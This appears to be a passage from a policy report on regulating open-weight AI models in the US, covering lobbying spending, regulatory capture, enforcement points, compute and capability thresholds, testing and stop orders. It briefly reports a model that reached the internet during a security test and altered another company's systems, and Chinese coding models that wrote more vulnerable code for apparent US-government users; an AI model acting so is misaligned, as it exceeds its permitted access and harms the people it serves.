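|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | January to June | Yes, after publication | digi.no |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | January to June | Yes | digi.no |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January to June | No | digi.no |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January to June | Yes, after publication | digi.no |
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September | Yes | Gold |
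| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July to September | Yes | Infobae |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July to September | No | Infobae |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July to September | Yes, after publication | Infobae |

Google and Microsoft together spent twice as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of the year. Spending grew faster at the two closed labs, nearly tripling at Anthropic and almost doubling at OpenAI from a year earlier. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, while the companies' own headline figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of another accounting method, so small gaps between the companies' figures are not meaningful.

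The totals also include lobbying on many issues other than open weights. Google and Meta lobby on privacy, advertising and antitrust cases. In the third quarter, Anthropic's topics included chip export controls, children's online safety and data centre electricity costs, and Nvidia's included export controls and competition policy. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*). That protection could let rivals warn one another about attacks, but would also make it easier for leading developers to coordinate. None of these topics is an explicit request to restrict open weights.

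Lobbying disclosures would leave out much of what happened in July. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time, so a chief executive who phones a cabinet secretary usually doesn't appear. Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before officials presented the framework, according to Mitchell. Altman also met lawmakers and White House officials that week, mainly to preview OpenAI's next model, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

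### What policy experts say about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly worried that industry would cause there to be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These worries are closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to the fear that incumbents will write strict rules to keep out newcomers.

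Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned the influence of company money on academic research, and nine mentioned control of information that officials need. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

The study is a useful list of places to look for industry influence, but it relies on expert opinion from seventeen interviews. It can't show how often a channel of influence works, and the experts could have been repeating one another's views. Wei and colleagues also finished before the disputes of 2026, when industry was openly divided over open weights. Division should make capture harder because each side has reason to expose the other's claims, and in July it did. But the arguments officials heard came overwhelmingly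 from companies. The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

### Whether either side has captured policy

The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic captured policy fails Carpenter and Moss's test, first because policy did not move the way the two companies are said to have wanted. The administration imposed no ban and exempted open models from its review. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. At most, the two companies attempted capture, and the evidence for that comes largely from unnamed sources, apart from OpenAI's 2025 submission and the public warnings.

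It is easier to establish whether a ban would have hurt the public. A ban would have raised American buyers' costs and left attackers abroad free to download the same weights, as Amodei himself argued. Officials who adopted one at the request of two closed developers would have come close to meeting the test. Mandatory testing of the most capable models, which Anthropic openly requests, is harder to judge because nobody yet knows whether the public would gain more in safety than it lost in competition.

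The coalition behind the letter comes closer to meeting the test. It acted deliberately, spent more, and got most of what it wanted within two weeks. Officials told the Times that they changed course after the outcry. But two other explanations fit the same dates. The administration had already shelved an Entity List decision in June to protect relations with Beijing, and industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. K3's results in the British and American hacking tests also gave Lutnick a reason for calm unrelated to lobbying.

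It is also unclear whether the coalition's success harmed the public. Chinese developers were very unlikely to volunteer K3 for an American review, so exempting them changed little. The exemption matters more for American companies such as Nvidia, which could publish a dangerous model without the government examining it first. No such model is known to exist, but if one were published, the July campaign would look like corrosive capture.

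The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres later gave Anthropic something it had openly asked for. The rule could reduce the supply of open weights more than the July proposals that officials dropped would have. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, might slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Closed developers would then face weaker competition. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Officials and legislators had their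 own reasons for the rule, so Anthropic's support does not show that Anthropic caused it.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the August framework, arguing that the agencies carrying it out cannot claim executive privilege. The text would show exactly what the exemption covers. Drafts and emails would be more useful because they could show who proposed the exemption and when, and whether OpenAI or Anthropic had asked for something stricter.

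## Whether rules can address the danger without shutting out smaller developers

Both sides in the dispute rely on assumptions about enforcement. If everyone ignored a limit on open weights, it would neither stop attackers nor protect the leading companies from cheap competitors. The worst case is a limit that law-abiding businesses obey and attackers ignore, because it would reduce competition without reducing the danger. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban at all.

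### Where a government could enforce a limit

| Where the American rule applies | Lawful American users | Determined misusers | Foreign laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lose new American open models | Switch to foreign models | Unaffected |
| Hosting site | Lose the easy way to download | Use copies elsewhere | Lose their main American platform |
| Cloud company | Lose ready-to-use versions | Rent servers abroad | Lose American customers |
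| Business user | Government contractors and some others must stop | Unaffected | Lose some customers |
| Chips | Get fewer new open models later | Keep existing models | Train more slowly |

A rule on developers does the most to prevent misuse, because if Meta or Nvidia obeys an order not to publish a model, no one can download it. The US government cannot give that order to Moonshot or DeepSeek, but the Chinese government can. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging Chinese system in which developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

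Officials could order Hugging Face to remove a model's files after publication, but copies also circulate on mirror sites and file-sharing networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Kimi K3 is among the largest open models, yet a compressed copy of 1.4 terabytes would take only about 31 hours to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. Renting the eight chips needed to run it would cost about $24 an hour, and the rental company need not be American.

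MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people exaggerate this difficulty because misusers would need a platform like Hugging Face or servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban can reach. He compares the ban with gun laws and with laws against child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The images are the closer comparison because anyone can copy them, as with model weights. Laws against them keep them off mainstream services but don't eliminate them. MacCarthy expects a ban to make models that fail the review unattractive to ordinary companies, and he is probably right. But those companies are also the customers whose choices restrain closed developers, so the ban would weaken that restraint. It would have to stop enough misuse to justify this loss, which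 is plausible only for very dangerous models.

Cloud companies can easily remove a model from those they offer. Most American businesses that use the largest open models would then lose access, because few run such models themselves. It is harder for cloud companies to know what customers run on rented chips. Large American hosts already need permission from Moonshot, a Chinese company, to use K3 commercially, because its licence requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue.

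Rules on business users work best when the government is the customer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models runs through government purchasing, including a December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. She doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful. Beyond government contracts, officials would have to find out which model a company runs on its own servers and where it came from. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March as Japan's largest model with some government funding, was found to be built on DeepSeek V3 when people inspected its configuration files. An Atlantic Council commentary asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or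 a version later hosted in Europe. Small companies without legal departments would have the most trouble answering such questions.

The November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centres, the subject of National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), applies to suppliers, who are furthest from the user. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for 4,736 units, so the limit is about 2,500 H100s. At the speeds assumed in this report's earlier examples, 2,500 chips would take about 15 months to train a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

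The limit therefore seriously hinders foreign laboratories that want to train new frontier models, but it does not affect anyone running an existing one. It also adds costs for cloud companies that have nothing to do with open weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Smaller cloud companies in those countries now face requirements that the largest American companies mostly avoid.

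### When one country's limit still helps

If only the United States limits releases, the safety gained depends on whether American developers are ahead. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that could help with an attack no existing open model can support, and Chinese open models would reach the same level in six months. Blocking the release gives defenders those six months. If a Chinese model such as Kimi can already help with the attack, blocking the American model gives defenders no extra time, and American customers lose an alternative to the closed services. The strongest open models of 2026 were Chinese, so most limits on American open models would have given defenders no extra time. Shutting down American open-weight development would shift the worldwide spread of open AI towards Chinese models, according to another Just Security article.

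The exception is a company that publishes a model as strong as the best closed ones. AISI's estimate of the gap on cyber tasks suggests that such a release would make those cyber abilities available to everyone four to seven months early. Most American companies with models that strong don't want to publish them, but MacCarthy notes that Meta plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. During a security test, the model's predecessor reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the system, and it altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the new version is no reason to test it less thoroughly.

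A domestic limit also helps when the danger is to the person using the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites CAISI tests in which attackers were on average 12 times more likely to hijack software agents built on DeepSeek than agents built on American models. It also cites a Booz Allen report that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. A purchasing rule can protect a government department from these faults even if foreign attackers keep the weights. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same tests, so the faults don't come from openness itself. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a back door.

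Limits on the most dangerous models would be far more useful if China cooperated. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if every model, open or closed, had to comply with its safety rules to enter the American market. China's draft export controls are a step in a compatible direction, but the government's reasons are partly commercial, and it might protect its own leading companies.

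### A small laboratory under two kinds of threshold

Suppose a laboratory with twelve employees downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it on 64 chips for ten days. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $46,000. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the laboratory adds:

64 × 864,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.5 × 10²² operations

The fine-tuning uses less than 0.03 per cent of the compute that went into the original model. If the law counts both training runs, as the FRONTIER Act does on one reading, the laboratory becomes the developer of a frontier model and owes a transparency report. If the report takes $150,000 of legal and technical work, it costs more than three times as much as the fine-tuning. If the law counts only the laboratory's own compute, the total is about 1/1,800 of the threshold and the laboratory owes nothing. The European Commission's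 guidelines take a middle route, under which someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, here about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

If two laboratories use the same amount of compute to modify a model, any compute threshold will cover both or neither, whatever they train the model to do. Suppose the original model scores 45 out of 100 on a test of practical help with biological weapons, and regulators worry about anything above 60. One laboratory teaches it to read contracts, and its score falls to 44. Another trains it on detailed virology protocols, and its score rises to 65. A capability threshold set at 60 would cover only the second laboratory.

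Nobody knows which models exceed a capability threshold until someone has tested them. If a full evaluation costs $600,000, requiring one from every fine-tuner would cost the contract-reading laboratory thirteen times what it spends on computing. A capability rule with that requirement could shut out more small developers than a compute rule.

Regulators could avoid this by testing the original model more thoroughly. The tester would retrain it to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and record the highest score a well-funded attacker could reach. If a $1 million attempt reaches only 55, a $46,000 project is unlikely to pass 60, and regulators could exempt people who adapt the model unless they train it on specified hazardous data. If the attempt reaches 65, such a rule would bar the developer from publishing the weights until it made them safer, and the contract-reading laboratory would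 have no model to adapt in the meantime. Small companies would avoid the testing bill but would not be guaranteed a supply of models. The test would also need repeating as attackers' methods improved.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. At the recent pace of improvement in training methods, a developer could in two years match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the compute, and fall well under the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch that model would also cover many harmless models. Compute is still easy to use as a first filter because a developer knows its total before training begins.

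Revenue thresholds burden small companies the least, but they are also the least related to how dangerous a model is, because a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from a release that thousands of people could misuse. Revenue is a better basis for deciding who pays for an audit than for deciding whether a model needs a test.

The abandoned AI diffusion rule of 2025 contained a more promising idea. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their developers had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train them. A release rule could similarly let American developers publish any model no more dangerous than those the public can already download. They could match Kimi without a full test, but would need one to go further.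 This would remove the limits that reduce competition without improving safety. Comparing the danger of two models would still require tests, but these would cost less than proving that a model is safe.

### The same tests, with public money

MacCarthy wants the government to test open and closed models alike. The usual objection is that users can strip out an open model's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls those safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can monitor its fine-tuning customers and cut them off.

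The tests should therefore use models in the form attackers could use, which means testing an open model without its safeguards and a closed one with whatever safeguards the tester can't get around. An open model would then fail at a lower level of ability than a closed one. This would put open developers at a disadvantage, but one based on a real difference in danger, unlike the disadvantage created by requiring a shutdown switch regardless of what the model can do.

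In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the choice between fully open and fully closed AI. In a separate opinion article, Özcan and colleagues argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society could make open-weight models safer. Unlike release rules, preparation can help a hospital recover quickly from a cyberattack whether the attacker used an American, Chinese or closed model, and it doesn't require small developers to pay for a licence.

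Public money can cover most of the cost of testing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year could give CAISI a robust testing capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. At $600,000 each, that would pay for 100 full evaluations. The sum is less than 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its pace in the first half of 2026, so a small levy on the largest developers could cover it.

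A free test can still exclude a small developer if the result arrives too late. The article's author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. The British and American assessment of K3 took days. A statute could set a 30-day deadline and let the developer publish if the agency missed it. That would protect developers from delay, but an overworked agency could let out a dangerous model that nobody could recall. Officials could limit automatic approval to models that pass a quick preliminary test.

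### Delays, vetted access and public compute

Seger and colleagues' idea of selling access first and publishing the weights later need not burden developers much. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, so an open developer can evidently accept a wait of eleven days. A compulsory six-month delay for all open models would do much more harm. If open models are now about four months behind closed ones, the delay would put them about ten months behind, and they would compete with a closed model only after a developer like Anthropic had earned most of its money from it. A delay makes more sense for the few models that score near a danger threshold, and only if foreign developers of equal ability also wait.

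Vetted access would let approved researchers study weights that the public can't download. It would preserve much of the safety research that depends on weights, and a university could get access without paying for a frontier training run. It would do little for competition, because researchers allowed to study a model usually aren't allowed to sell products built on it. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a researcher. A Just Security article opposing blanket export controls on open models warns that making developers check who their users are would destroy "the core of open access" and recommends deciding model by model instead.

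Public compute, by contrast, adds competitors but does nothing about danger by itself. At $83 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten runs a year would cost $830 million before salaries and failed experiments, or about a twentieth of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. The most advanced models cost far more, so such a programme would produce good open models somewhat behind the frontier. The government could require anyone who used the chips to submit the resulting model for testing, and a small laboratory might gladly accept this in return for compute it could not otherwise afford.

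### Stop orders with judges and end dates

Rules that let a government block dangerous releases are harder to write for model weights because it is unsettled whether weights count as speech. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. Court cases over encryption suggest that these protections would be published criteria, firm deadlines and prompt judicial review.

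Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, but they last a long time for this market. A provisional order of 45 days followed by one final order of 90 days would block a release for 135 days. That is slightly longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones, so a developer could win its case after its model had stopped mattering. To avoid this, a judge would need to hear a case about unpublished weights within a couple of weeks. But if the order simply expired, the developer could publish a dangerous model, and no later order could undo the release. The government should therefore have to prove its case quickly, and be able to renew the order if it does.

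Customers should be able to sue as well. A customer, not Anthropic, brought the challenge to the Fable 5 order described by Mayer Brown. A large developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate. Small companies that depend on the model risk less by suing and may be the only ones willing to challenge an order in court.

### Separating models from infrastructure

Structural separation, as in Jayapal's plan to stop companies from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure, addresses concentration directly and would prevent cloud companies from favouring their own models over those of smaller competitors. It would not make models safer, and it could reduce the supply of open weights. Nvidia publishes models partly to sell chips, and if the law made it choose between the two, it would almost certainly keep the chip business. A narrower rule requiring cloud services and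 hosting sites to treat outside models equally would preserve Nvidia's incentive to publish models, though regulators would have to watch for subtler favouritism.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a condition on the antitrust safe harbour that the leading laboratories have requested from Congress. The safe harbour would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions passed independent risk evaluations.

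The Manhattan Institute argues that American open releases are now voluntary one-offs that developers cannot plan around. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the site in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of the Chinese models carried one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of the American ones. A steady supply of American weights would let small companies build on open models without relying on a Chinese supplier, and hosting companies would compete to run the models cheaply.

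The strongest objection is that the laboratories would have little reason to publish a model good enough to beat the Chinese ones. To do so, an American release would have to be less than about four months behind the best closed models. Such a release from Anthropic would compete with the models that earn most of its revenue. A laboratory could decline the safe harbour, or accept it and publish something weaker. It could even benefit if its model failed the risk evaluation, because it could then keep cooperating with its rivals without having to publish. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the releases must be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It argues that a zone meeting all three conditions exists, "even if it is narrow".

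Congress could reduce the problem by suspending the safe harbour whenever a laboratory missed a release, even because of a failed evaluation, and by setting a minimum level of performance relative to the best foreign open model. Both changes would make laboratories less willing to join and would pressure evaluators to pass doubtful models. Cooperation among the leaders also carries a risk of collusion, because rivals that may legally discuss distillation will find it easier to discuss prices and release dates. The exemption would therefore have to cover only specific security information. Trading legal protection for open releases is more attractive for smaller models, which help startups with routine work and take fewer customers from the best closed models.

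### Two proposals for Chinese models

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would make access to the American market depend on passing tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. The tests would apply to every frontier model, regardless of its origin or whether its weights were public. The article does not settle who would run the tests. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and the proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI manage a network of approved auditors. The article calls a neutral international agency preferable in the long run. It would leave accusations of distillation to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude products that infringe American intellectual property.

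China might refuse to submit models to an American agency, but it already requires foreign companies to pass its own content review before offering AI to the Chinese public. Refusal would also matter less for open weights than for closed models, because testers can download the weights and examine them without the developer's help. A failed test would remove a model from American hosts and lawful businesses, but attackers could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

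Just Security's other proposal, to test, standardise and then restrict, would also avoid a rushed ban but lead to tougher limits on Chinese models. The government would publish test results, develop voluntary standards with American developers, and rely on cloud companies and federal purchasers to adopt them. The Commerce Department could then use its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains to bar American companies from hosting particular models or sending requests to Chinese services. The article cites two precedents. In 2024 Commerce prohibited products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because the company was subject to Russian law, regardless of how well its software worked. In 2025 it restricted a whole category of Chinese technology in connected cars.

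The Kaspersky approach would let Commerce ban a model that had passed every safety test, which would make the tests nearly irrelevant to a Chinese developer. The proposed standards would also measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Publishing whether a model repeats Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square would help buyers, but making the result a condition of hosting would give American officials a say in which political answers a model may offer. Civil-liberties groups hoped open weights would prevent a danger close to this one. The proposal to regulate all models equally fits better with competition, and its narrower tests leave less room for political judgement.

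### Where the two sides could agree

| Design | Risk reduced | Burden on small and open developers | Main remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Some, but less as training methods improve | Heavy if it counts the original model's training | Who counts as the developer |
| Revenue threshold | Little, if a small developer has a dangerous model | Light | Whether small developers may skip tests |
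| Capability test of the original model | Most, within the countries that apply it | Light for fine-tuners, heavy for a developer whose model fails | What follows a failed test |
| Public funding for tests | Depends on the rule it supports | Very light | Who runs the tests |
| Six-month delay for all open models | Some months of protection | Heavy | Whether to delay harmless models |
| Vetted access for researchers | Little directly | Light, but little help to competitors | Whether it replaces publication |
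| Public compute | None directly | Reduces their costs | Who pays and who gets the chips |
| Short stop orders with court review | High before publication, low afterwards | Moderate | Evidence needed and length of orders |
| Separation of models from infrastructure | None directly | May end subsidies for open models | Whether large companies help or harm openness |

Few organisations on either side now openly want a blanket ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported in July that both companies opposed one. In the industry letter, as published by Microsoft, the signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", and Just Security quotes them as accepting "proportionate safeguards". Anthropic supports exempting less capable models from tests. Publicly funded capability tests, exemptions for startups and universities, and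 prompt court review therefore fit what both sides say they want. Public compute has support from advocates of open weights, and supporters of testing have no obvious reason to oppose it.

Other critics set narrower conditions. Sharma wants the government to inspect open and closed models alike, and to limit foreign models mainly where the government is the buyer. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* allows for narrow limits on Chinese models in infrastructure. Stout would keep a healthy mix of open and closed models and drop export controls that do not work. None of these positions rules out a well-designed test, though Cato and Stout would probably object to a broad one.

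The hardest disagreement is over what should happen when an open model fails a safety test, because its developer cannot rely on filters and monitoring as the developer of a closed model can. Supporters of restriction think the test exists to keep such models private, while many advocates of open weights would call that a ban on the models that matter most for competition. Money for testing, exemptions for startups and faster courts would not settle this dispute. Methods for removing dangerous abilities before publication might, because a developer could then pass the test and still publish a useful model. These methods work better for biology than for hacking, so regulators may find it easier to agree on a release limit for models that could help cause a pandemic than for models that are good at finding software flaws.
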